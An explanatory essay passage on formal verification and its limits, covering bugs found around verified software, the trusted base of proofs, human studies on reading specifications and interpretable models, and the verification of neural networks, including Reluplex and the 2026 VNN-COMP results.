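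DARPA, the research agency of the US military, later funded a trial of seL4 in an unmanned Boeing helicopter. Professional attackers began with full control of one Linux system on the helicopter's mission computer and could not break out of it. A single trial is weaker evidence than the compiler tests, but it tested the proved property against deliberate attack.

### A sorting bug that testing had missed

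Tim Peters wrote the sorting program TimSort for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it without a proof that it was correct. When Stijn de Gouw and colleagues tried to verify the Java version in 2015, they found that its main invariant could become false.

TimSort divides a list into runs, stretches that are already in order, and merges them. It keeps a record of the lengths of the runs it has not yet merged. According to the invariant, each run in the record is longer than the next one and longer than the next two together. Lengths that obey this rule grow so quickly from the end of the record to its beginning that a record of 40 entries was supposed to be enough for any Java array.

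After adding a run, the program checked the rule only near the end of the record. Suppose the lengths are 120, 80, 25 and 20, which obey the rule, and a run of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the program merges the runs of 25 and 20, leaving 120, 80, 45 and 30. It then stops, because 80 is more than 45 + 30 and 45 is more than 30. But 120 is less than 80 + 45, so the rule is broken one place further back than the program checks.

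If enough of these violations occur, the record runs out of room and Java stops with an error. De Gouw and colleagues constructed an array of about 67 million items that caused this. Like the binary search bug, the fault appears only with very large inputs, which helps explain why years of heavy use had not exposed it.

De Gouw and colleagues proposed checking one place further back and proved that this change prevents the error. Python's developers adopted the fix. Java's developers made the record longer instead, and in 2018 Nicolas Auger and colleagues showed that it was still too short.

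### Bugs around verified distributed systems

A distributed system is a group of computers that must agree on shared data even when machines fail or messages are lost. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

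Eleven of the bugs were in the shim, the unproved code that connects the proved program to the network and the disk. In Chapar, for example, a network packet that arrived twice could make the stored data inconsistent. Three were in specifications and two in verification tools. The researchers also searched for mistakes in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none.

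The three systems were research prototypes, so the number of bugs is weak evidence about commercial software, but the bugs' location matches the CompCert results. Fonseca and colleagues also built tests for the boundary between proved and unproved code, and these tests could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

### What a proof takes on trust

These cases show that the trusted base includes the specification. The missing limit in CompCert's processor description was a specification error, and so were three of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found. Nobody can prove that a specification captures everything its users want, but people can test it and compare it with existing programs. *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* describes one such effort by Paradigm, an investment firm that has written a formal description of Solidity, a language for blockchain programs.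 Paradigm expects that its description still differs from the real language in many undetected ways, so it invites people to find the differences.

A proof also relies on assumptions about the program's environment, such as how the network delivers messages and what happens to a file if the machine loses power. Most of the bugs in the distributed systems occurred because assumptions like these did not hold. The code that has to make them true is often dull and easy to leave out of the proof.

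The verifier can be wrong too. Regehr's *Looking for Missed Alarm Bugs in a Formal Verification Tool* describes tests of Alive2, which checks whether LLVM's optimisations preserve the meaning of a program. The tests revealed hardly any wrong optimisations that Alive2 would accept, though Regehr suspects that there are still some involving less tested features. Linux contains a simpler verifier, which checks small programs, known as eBPF programs, before the kernel runs them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, found a new bug in this verifier.

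Lean's small kernel reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The essay *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* contains a bet that within a year a false Lean "proof" will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems. Another person named in the essay disputes this prediction.

If the proof is about source code, the trusted base also includes the compiler. Yang and colleagues point out that a faulty C compiler could undermine the proof of seL4. In 2013 seL4's developers addressed this by proving that the compiled kernel matched the C code on one type of ARM processor. Tom's Hardware reports that a Google DeepMind team verified the encryption library of the messaging app Signal by working directly on the compiled program. Neither proof depends on the compiler being correct, but both depend on an accurate formal description of the processor's instructions.

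Finally, the hardware has to match that description. On some memory chips, reading one row very many times can flip bits in neighboring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A program's proof cannot prevent this, because the value in memory changes without any instruction changing it. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that extract secrets from the side effects of instructions that a processor starts early and then abandons. Formal descriptions of processors usually omit those side effects.

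### Keeping a proof valid

Changing a proved program can break its proof even if the new code is correct. While seL4 was in development, its team added a feature that affected less than 5% of the code but interacted with many of the kernel's invariants. Repairing the proof took about one person-year. The seL4 proofs have since grown to around a million lines.

Proofs can also stop working when nobody has changed the program. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes code for copying memory safely that he had written in SPARK, a language designed for verification, and proved correct seven years earlier. The latest version of the prover searched for proofs differently and could no longer confirm some of the steps. Ochem expected the repair to take him several days and gave it to an AI agent, which finished in about an hour, most of it spent running the prover.

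Ochem is an executive at AdaCore, which sells tools for SPARK. His example was favourable because the code was already correct and contained many notes to guide the prover, and the prover could check every repair. A change that makes an old invariant false is harder, because someone has to find a new one. In *High Voltage*, Galois, which also sells verification, says it hopes AI will reduce the work from person-years to person-days, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown this at scale.

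### Testing code after proving it

Several practitioners now also test their proved programs. Apple verified its implementations of two encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source* (2026) reports that the proof work exposed a missing step in an early version, which could have produced wrong output in rare cases. Apple fixed the error before release and thinks ordinary testing would probably have missed it, but still recommends combining proof with conventional methods.

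In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a Lean-verified version of zlib, a data compression program, with unusual inputs. According to a passage that jmason (2026) quotes, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the program's own code. The runs also exposed two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was a buffer overflow, an attempt to write past the end of a block of memory. It was in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on, so it could affect other verified programs.

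The number of bugs in a "verified" product can depend on which code one counts. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in encryption libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography. It also quotes Cryspen's reply that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself. Both claims can be true if the faults are in unproved parts of the same libraries, but a customer who installs the whole library is still exposed to them.

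The most sceptical report comes from Antithesis, a company that sells software testing. According to Inc. Russia, its chief executive, Will Wilson, said that the company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found further faults in the verified code. The article does not give a source for the claim or the number and location of the faults. The faults could have been in the specification, the surrounding code or the tools, so the report is poor evidence that proofs fail. Wilson also has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

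Antithesis makes a similar claim about Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data on several computers identical. In a passage that skybrian quotes in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, the company reports that every implementation it has tested had bugs that broke the protocol's central guarantee, "despite the investment in formal methods". But the company does not say in the passage that anyone had proved these programs correct, and people often verify only a protocol's design and then write the program by hand.

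In Signals and Threads' *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026), Wilson accepted that some problems call for proof, but argued that testing can handle many more problems than most people realise. The interview was published by the trading firm Jane Street, which is a customer of Antithesis and an investor in it. Wilson also pointed out that if a function takes a single 32-bit integer, a test can try every value. There are about 4.3 billion of them, which takes roughly four seconds at a billion a second, and the result is as conclusive as a proof for that function on that machine.

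## How far people can read pseudocode and formal specifications

Even when a machine has checked the proof that a program meets its specification, someone has to read the specification and judge whether it describes what the users want. Anyone who repairs or adapts the program also has to understand its steps. Researchers call both specifications and programs interpretable, but they use the word in several senses.

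Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work through every calculation by hand in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, number and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns the procedure that trains the model. For a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, one can prove that training reaches a single solution. Lipton wrote that nobody could guarantee in advance that training a deep network would work on a new problem.

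Later writers changed the third sense. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) defines it as the ability to understand the procedure by which a model produces its output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) requires the mathematical process from input to output to be open to scrutiny. Taken literally, the 2026 requirement would admit a network with published weights, because anyone can inspect each multiplication. The 2020 version is more useful for comparing networks with algorithms, since it requires understanding and also applies to programs that were not trained.

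### Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm

Edsger Dijkstra devised his best-known algorithm in 1956, by his own account in about twenty minutes and without pencil and paper. It finds the shortest distance from a starting point S to every other point on a map:

```
for each point v:
    dist[v] ← ∞
    mark v unfinished
dist[S] ← 0
while some point is unfinished:
    u ← the unfinished point with the smallest dist
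    mark u finished
    for each unfinished neighbour v of u:
        if dist[u] + length(u, v) < dist[v]:
            dist[v] ← dist[u] + length(u, v)
```

Suppose a map has four towns and five two-way roads: S–A with length 1, S–B with 4, A–B with 2, A–T with 6 and B–T with 3. The table gives the value of dist for each town after each pass.

| Town just finished | S | A | B | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
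| (start) | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| S | 0 | 1 | 4 | ∞ |
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| T | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The direct road from S to B has length 4, but when the program finishes A, it finds a route through A of length 3. When it finishes B, it reduces the recorded distance to T from 7 to 6.

Anyone can work through the algorithm on paper for a small map, so it is simulatable at that size. Nobody could follow the run on a map with a million junctions, even though the pseudocode would be the same length. Lipton noticed the opposite in decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of questions. The whole tree may be too large to take in, but each answer needs only a short path through it.

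To understand why the procedure works, one needs its invariant, which has two parts:

- For every finished point, dist is the true shortest distance from S.
- For every unfinished point, dist is the length of the shortest route from S on which every point before the last is finished, or ∞ if there is no such route.

At the start no point is finished, so the only route that counts is the one from S to itself, which has length 0.

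Suppose the invariant is true and u is the unfinished point with the smallest dist. Take any route from S to u, and let w be the first unfinished point on it, which may be u itself. The stretch up to w is at least dist[w] long, and dist[w] is at least dist[u], because u has the smallest dist of the unfinished points. If no road has a negative length, the rest of the route cannot make the total smaller. So no route from S to u is shorter than dist[u], and the program can mark u finished.

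The inner loop then restores the second part of the invariant by checking whether a route with u as its last stop is shorter than the best one so far. Routes that pass through u and then through an older finished point need no check, because the program already has a shortest route to that older point. The variant is the number of unfinished points, and when it reaches 0, the first part of the invariant covers the whole map.

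### Why the lengths must not be negative

The proof needs the precondition that no length is negative. The lengths of real roads always satisfy it, but a "length" can also stand for other quantities, such as the charge an electric car uses, which may be negative on a steep descent.

In one example, three one-way roads run from S to A with length 2, from S to B with length 3, and from B to A with length −2. After finishing S, the program has 2 for A and 3 for B. It picks A, the smaller, and fixes its distance at 2. It finds the route through B, with length 3 − 2 = 1, only when it finishes B, and by then it no longer changes A. The proof fails at the step which says that the rest of the route cannot reduce the total, because here w is B and the road from B to A subtracts 2.

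Some versions of the pseudocode also update finished points, and on this map they would correct A's distance to 1. But if another one-way road of length 1 led from A to a point C, they would leave C's distance at 3, although the true distance is 2. The Bellman–Ford algorithm is slower but accepts negative lengths, provided no round trip has a negative total.

Following a procedure is much easier than judging whether it is the right one for the problem. A person who works through the three-road example by hand will carry out every step correctly and still get the wrong distance. Nothing in the steps shows the error, so to notice it the reader has to know the precondition or understand the proof well enough to see where it would fail.

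### What pseudocode leaves out

The line that picks the unfinished point with the smallest dist doesn't specify how to find that point. A program can search the whole list on every pass, or it can keep the points in a structure called a priority queue, which is much faster on large maps with few roads per junction. Both programs match the pseudocode, so a reader cannot tell from it how long either will take.

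Translating the symbol ∞ into code can cause a more serious problem. A 32-bit Java integer has no infinity, so a programmer may use the largest value, 2,147,483,647, instead. Suppose a road of length 5 connects two towns that cannot be reached from S. The program eventually picks one of them, adds 5 to its dist, and gets −2,147,483,644, because the sum wraps round as it did in Bloch's binary search. That is smaller than the other town's dist, so the program records it as that town's distance. The pseudocode is correct, because ∞ + 5 is not smaller than ∞. Pseudocode is readable partly because it omits such details, so someone who understands it still has to check the code.

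### Variables and hidden units

Dijkstra's algorithm is decomposable because its invariant gives each variable a meaning. In the first example, after the program finishes A, dist[T] is 7. This is the length of the best route from S to T through finished towns, which matches the invariant, although it is not the distance from S to T. The proof shows that dist has this meaning on every permitted map.

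A hidden unit is one of the intermediate numbers that a network calculates between its input and its output. Nobody assigns it a meaning, so researchers have to infer after training what it responds to. Lipton describes how Alexander Mordvintsev and colleagues tried to do this in 2015 by altering pictures to raise the values of chosen units in an image classifier. With some units, dog faces appeared throughout the picture, probably because the training data contained many animals.

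Such an experiment suggests what a unit does, but the unit may also respond to inputs nobody has tried. The network can give correct outputs even when the explanation is wrong, whereas Dijkstra's proof would fail if dist meant something else. A precise account of a network's mechanism can support a proof, as the next section describes, but someone has to discover it first.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) say that "interpretable" in formal logic research means roughly that most of the numbers in a specification have a meaning attached. They doubted that this was enough to help people check a system.

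### Testing specifications on people

Preconditions and postconditions describe the beginning and end of a run. A robot's specification also has to cover what happens in between, and engineers often write it in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. Signal temporal logic (STL) also includes measured quantities and time limits. For example, an STL formula can require that a robot's speed always stay below 5 between seconds 0 and 10.

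Siu and two colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where all three researchers work, later reported that developers across explainable AI rarely test their systems on people.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who stood still. Each participant saw 30 specifications for blue's plans and chose one of three answers: every plan that met the specification would win, no plan could meet it, or some plan that met it could lose.

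On average, participants answered 45% correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve specifications, so they were usually right about valid ones but wrong more often than right about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many looked for one winning plan and stopped there, although a valid specification has to rule out every losing plan.

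Each question presented the specification as a formula, indented English or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats, so unfamiliar symbols do not explain the result. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, yet they were equally confident when right and when wrong. The specifications were also short, with 17 to 49 symbols each.

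The task was new to all the participants, and they lost only a small bonus for mistakes. Siu and colleagues point out that experts seldom check specifications by hand and may need separate training to do so. The experiment is good evidence that a specification with a precise meaning can still be hard to check, but it is weaker evidence about engineers who have worked on one system for years.

In *STL*, a follow-up that Siu also worked on, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's accuracy with active learning, a standard teaching method in which learners work on the material themselves. One group had no active learning, one had it, and one had it with feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The groups did not differ significantly, so the teaching method cannot explain why the score was higher than in 2023.

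Experience with formal methods may help readers more than a course does. Siu and colleagues summarise studies from the 1990s in which computer scientists trained in Z, an older specification language, often fell back on everyday reasoning, especially when a formula was about familiar things. Years of experience with formal methods best predicted their accuracy. In a 2014 study, students on a specification course interpreted individual Z symbols correctly 89% of the time, but incomplete operations only 63% of the time.

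### How people misread temporal logic

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) examines which mistakes people make with linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of STL. The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's introduction to the logic contained an error that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

The researchers asked students on a logic course and other researchers with experience of the logic to translate short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table gives the share of wrong answers in the three main rounds.

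| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

Many errors followed a pattern. "Red until Green" requires that Green come on at some point, but half of the students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 gave at least one answer that ignored this. When writing formulas, people most often left out "always". Without it, a rule such as "if Red is on, Green is on" applies only to the first moment, so a system can break it at every later one.

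The slides for *Little Tricky Logic* include a subtler mistake. The task was to express that a red light is on at exactly one moment, and the wrong answer was:

```
(eventually Red) and (always (Red implies always not Red))
```

In this logic, "always" includes the present. If the light is ever on, the second half requires it to be off at that same moment, so nothing can satisfy the formula. The correct version puts "next" before the second "always".

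An engineer who used the wrong version as a requirement would probably notice, because no system could meet it. Using it as a precondition would be more dangerous. Every program satisfies a contract whose precondition is never true, so a verifier could accept any code.

Examples can help people find such errors. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates driving hazards into STL and uses a tool that takes a formula and produces a behaviour satisfying it. If the behaviour is not what the writer intended, the formula needs changing. The researchers found the tool useful even though they had backgrounds in logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a method in which people don't have to work with formulas. They label example behaviours and answer questions in plain language, and a program works out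 the specification. With both methods, people judge particular behaviours instead of all possible ones, which is easier but can miss a case that no example covers.

### Rudin's case for simple models

A learned model can also have a readable form. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use such models rather than opaque ones with explanations added afterwards. Her example is the prediction of whether a person will be arrested within two years. A program called CORELS learned these rules from data on people in Broward County, Florida:

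```
if age is 18–20 and sex is male: predict arrest
else if age is 21–23 and there are 2–3 prior offences: predict arrest
else if there are more than 3 prior offences: predict arrest
else: predict no arrest
```

On the same data, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use and that needs more than 130 items of information. Rudin points out that long forms make typing errors more likely. If each of 130 entries had a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake. COMPAS is opaque mainly because its formula is a trade secret. Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published the formula.

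Rudin's main objection to added explanations is that they cannot be fully faithful to the original model. Such an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agreed on every input, the original would be unnecessary. If they agree on 90% of inputs, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which those are. An explanation that agrees closely with the original can still misrepresent how it works. In the data Rudin discusses, age and criminal record are correlated with race, so an imitation that uses race might predict a model's outputs well even though the model never uses race.

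Rudin also denies that simple models must be less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income, she writes, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1%, while readable results helped the team find faults in the data and improve the predictions by more than that. She accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, and that simple models take more work to build. CORELS has to find the list of rules with the smallest value of

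(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ sets the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts allowed CORELS to find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

### Lipton's objection

Two years before Rudin's paper, Lipton had already argued that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, since each can grow too large to understand. A list of thousands of rules may be less transparent than a small neural network. A linear model may also need elaborate, hand-built inputs to match a network's accuracy, and its weights then no longer have an obvious meaning. Even simple weights can be misleading, because they depend on which other inputs the model includes. In a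 model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

Rudin's formula already penalises size, and she criticises older methods that use 200 conditions where 5 would do. So she and Lipton largely agree that a readable form is not enough. They differ more on how often a small, accurate model exists. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but much of her experience was with tables of meaningful data. Lipton warned that insisting on transparency could exclude models able to match or surpass people at complex tasks. Rudin's evidence is good for problems like the Florida one but has little bearing on tasks such as translation.

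Size limits how well people can read programs too. A machine can check a proof as long as seL4's, but people still have to read the specification, which also grows with the system.

### Whether a visible model helps people catch its mistakes

A small model may still not help its users. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this, in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. Participants saw a version with either two inputs (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, and were shown either the weights or only the prediction. The versions gave the same rounded prediction for all but one of the test flats, so the differences between them were almost entirely in presentation.

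People who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. Yet on ordinary flats, everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced the flat. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. In the third, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, except among participants warned that the flat was unusual.

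Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible weights distracted people from the flat itself. They also considered that people who had just guessed the model's prediction might have stuck too closely to that number. The difference remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing, so that cannot be the whole explanation. The results come from members of the public using one kind of model for one task, and professionals might do better.

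The model relied on something like an unstated precondition, that a flat has a normal ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Participants could follow its arithmetic without asking whether it suited this flat. The researchers designed the odd flats by reading the weights, noticing the large sum for each bathroom and working out which inputs would make the prediction absurd. They say this would have been harder with a black box. The participants who saw the weights could see the same sum, but their task was to estimate prices, not to look for inputs on which the model would fail.

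## What can be proved about a neural network

A neural network can have a contract, like a sorting program. The precondition is a region of inputs, and the postcondition is a constraint on the outputs. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in which the output Φ(x) must lie outside a set S of unsafe outputs for every input x in a region X. The weights are fixed after training, and most networks perform the same sequence of calculations on every input. They have no loops of unpredictable length, so a proof needs no loop invariant. Proof is still difficult because the calculations can branch in a great many ways.

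### Intervals, straight lines and case splits

Many networks consist of weighted sums and units that replace negative numbers with 0. Such a unit, a rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns its input z into max(0, z). This small network has two of them:

```
h1 ← max(0, x1 − x2)
h2 ← max(0, x2 − x1)
y  ← h1 + h2
```

The precondition is that x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and the postcondition is that y is at most 1.5. The contract holds because y is the distance between x1 and x2, which cannot exceed 1.

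Interval arithmetic is the way to look for a proof that takes the least computation. It replaces each number with the range of values it can take and works forward through the network. Here x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h2, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the contract, because the calculation treats h1 and h2 as independent, although they can never both be positive.

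A case split restores the connection between h1 and h2. If x1 ≥ x2, then h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 1, so y is at most 1. If x1 < x2, then h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 1, so y is at most 1. The two cases cover every permitted input, so they prove a tighter bound than the contract requires.

Better bounds can sometimes replace a split. When z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, which is a straight line. So h1 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, and h2 is at most (x2 − x1 + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds cancels x1 and x2 and leaves y ≤ 1. The best current verifiers rely on straight-line bounds like these, but a straight line cannot exactly match a function that bends. For x between −1 and 1, the function max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) never exceeds 0.5, yet the tightest straight-line bounds on its two units give a limit of only 0.75. Splitting on the sign of x lowers the limit to 0.5.

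Any unit whose input can be either positive or negative may need a split, and k such units have up to 2ᵏ combinations. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. To avoid checking most of these, verifiers split one unit at a time and recalculate the bounds after each split. If the new bounds prove the contract in one branch, the verifier can drop that branch and all the combinations in it. This method, called branch and bound, often finishes quickly, but nobody can guarantee that it will.

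A verifier can also split the input ranges. In the small network, cutting the range of x1 at 0.5 lets interval arithmetic prove y ≤ 1.5 in both halves. Halving the range of every input gives 32 regions for a network with five inputs, but about 10⁹²⁴ for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 inputs.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether some input in a region violates the postcondition is NP-complete. The growth in cases therefore reflects the difficulty of the problem, not just a weakness of existing methods. A method that always solved this problem quickly would also quickly solve thousands of others that have no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

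One of those problems is satisfiability, which means finding yes-or-no values that make every clause in a list true. A typical clause is "a or not b or c". If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the expression 1 − max(0, b − a − c) is 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, so one ReLU can represent it. The expression x − max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be 0 excludes values such as a half. A verifier that could quickly decide whether all the clause expressions can equal 1 at once would therefore solve satisfiability quickly. The result is about the hardest networks anyone could construct, and the networks people train may be easier to verify.

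Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, postpones case splits because they may turn out to be unnecessary. Apart from its ReLUs, a network consists of linear formulas, and *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) notes that standard software handles these easily. Reluplex looks for a violation while temporarily allowing a ReLU's output to be wrong for its input, then tries to correct the mismatches. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adds that in many cases Reluplex never has to split.

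For the small network above, a violation is an input that makes y greater than 1.5. The linear formulas alone allow x1 = x2 = 0, h1 = 1 and h2 = 0.6, which gives y = 1.6. But h1 should be max(0, 0) = 0. If Reluplex sets h1 to 0, then h2 has to be 1.6 to keep y at 1.6, and h2 can't be more than 1. If repairs like this keep failing, Reluplex splits a ReLU into its two cases. Here neither case has a solution, so no violation exists.

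*DeepSafe* (2017) describes Reluplex as sound, meaning it never accepts a false contract, and complete, meaning it always finds either a proof or a counterexample given enough time. No verifier can be both for ordinary programs with loops, but one can be for ReLU networks because the number of cases, however large, is finite.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. The prototype replaced a very large lookup table with 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network's five inputs describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn. The system recommends the option with the lowest score.

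One of the ten properties applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at 60 feet per second or less, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The score for "clear of conflict" must then be at most 1,500. Engineers could write this contract because every input is a physical quantity with a known meaning. Reluplex's checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish, but the networks were about ten times larger than those earlier methods could handle.

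### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest round of an annual contest between verifiers. The organisers ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, comes from a team led by the University of Illinois and combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the instances involve very small networks that classify sentences, and it solved 91% of the rest. The table gives its results on some of the benchmarks.

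| Benchmark | Weights per network | Postcondition | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Safe scores for aircraft advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same class for reworded sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | Same class after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
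| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | Same class after pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | Same class after pixel changes | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. The property with the 1,500 limit holds for all 45 networks. Of the 47 counterexamples, 39 violate a related property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option in the same situation. Some of the counterexamples may not reveal faults in the prototype, because the competition checks several properties on more networks than the 2017 study did.

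A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, a well-known image classifier, but α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unsolved. Transformers multiply computed values by one another and use exponentials, and both operations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformer benchmark also excludes images that a simple method could verify, while some of the VGGNet16 instances allow changes to only one pixel.

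No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, which restrict most of their weights to 1 and −1 to save memory and energy. The tool α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances.

Developers can train a network so that proofs about it are easier, but the network then makes more mistakes. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained such networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. One of them classified 83.54% of the test images correctly, whereas ordinary networks classify more than 95% correctly. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved that its answers for 66.04% of the images would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. For changes of up to 8/255, the best results came from a network trained for that range, which classified 57.19% of the images correctly, with proofs for 35.49%.

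### When the verifier is wrong

Nobody knows the right answer to most of the instances in advance, so the competition's organisers look for disagreement between tools. If one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. If the output violates the contract, the tool that reported a proof loses 150 points, whereas a correct answer earns 10. If no tool finds a counterexample, the organisers accept the proof.

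Under this rule, an entrant can get credit for answers it has not proved. One entrant, SobolBox, tries many inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports the contract as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition accepted 204 of them and penalised two of SobolBox's answers.

A benchmark with few counterexamples can fail to expose a verifier that claims to prove false properties. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, while the next best tool managed 123. But Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) warn in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that this benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, because its designers had removed most images for which an attack program could find a counterexample.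 ACT received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks, so its 200 reported proofs need independent confirmation.

Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 incorrect results across all the tools. This total also includes correct reports of a violation that came with a missing or invalid counterexample, so it does not measure how often verifiers accept false contracts. Agate, an early prototype, accounts for 955 of the incorrect results, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result, on SoundnessBench. The tool's own developers had proposed this benchmark, whose problems include deliberately hidden counterexamples.

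Some benchmarks have known answers. One contains 100 networks built from satisfiability problems, half with a solution and half without, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Vibecheck also solved them all, and finished second overall with no incorrect results. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool from Anthropic. This record is good evidence that Vibecheck works, but nobody has proved it correct.

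Rounding is also a problem, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the network runs on a processor that rounds after each step. A similar mismatch caused the binary search bug. In 2026 the organisers began to distinguish clear violations from those that appear only within a tolerance of 0.0001. A counterexample of the second kind earns points but cannot refute another tool's proof.

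The organisers hope to eventually require a proof that a separate program can check. Users could then trust a small checker, like Lean's kernel, instead of the verifier.

### No formula for a pedestrian

A contract for a sorting program can define "ascending order" exactly, but one for a pedestrian detector would need a precondition such as "the image shows a pedestrian". Nobody has a formula that separates the pixel values of such images from all others, and if engineers had one, they could use it as the detector.

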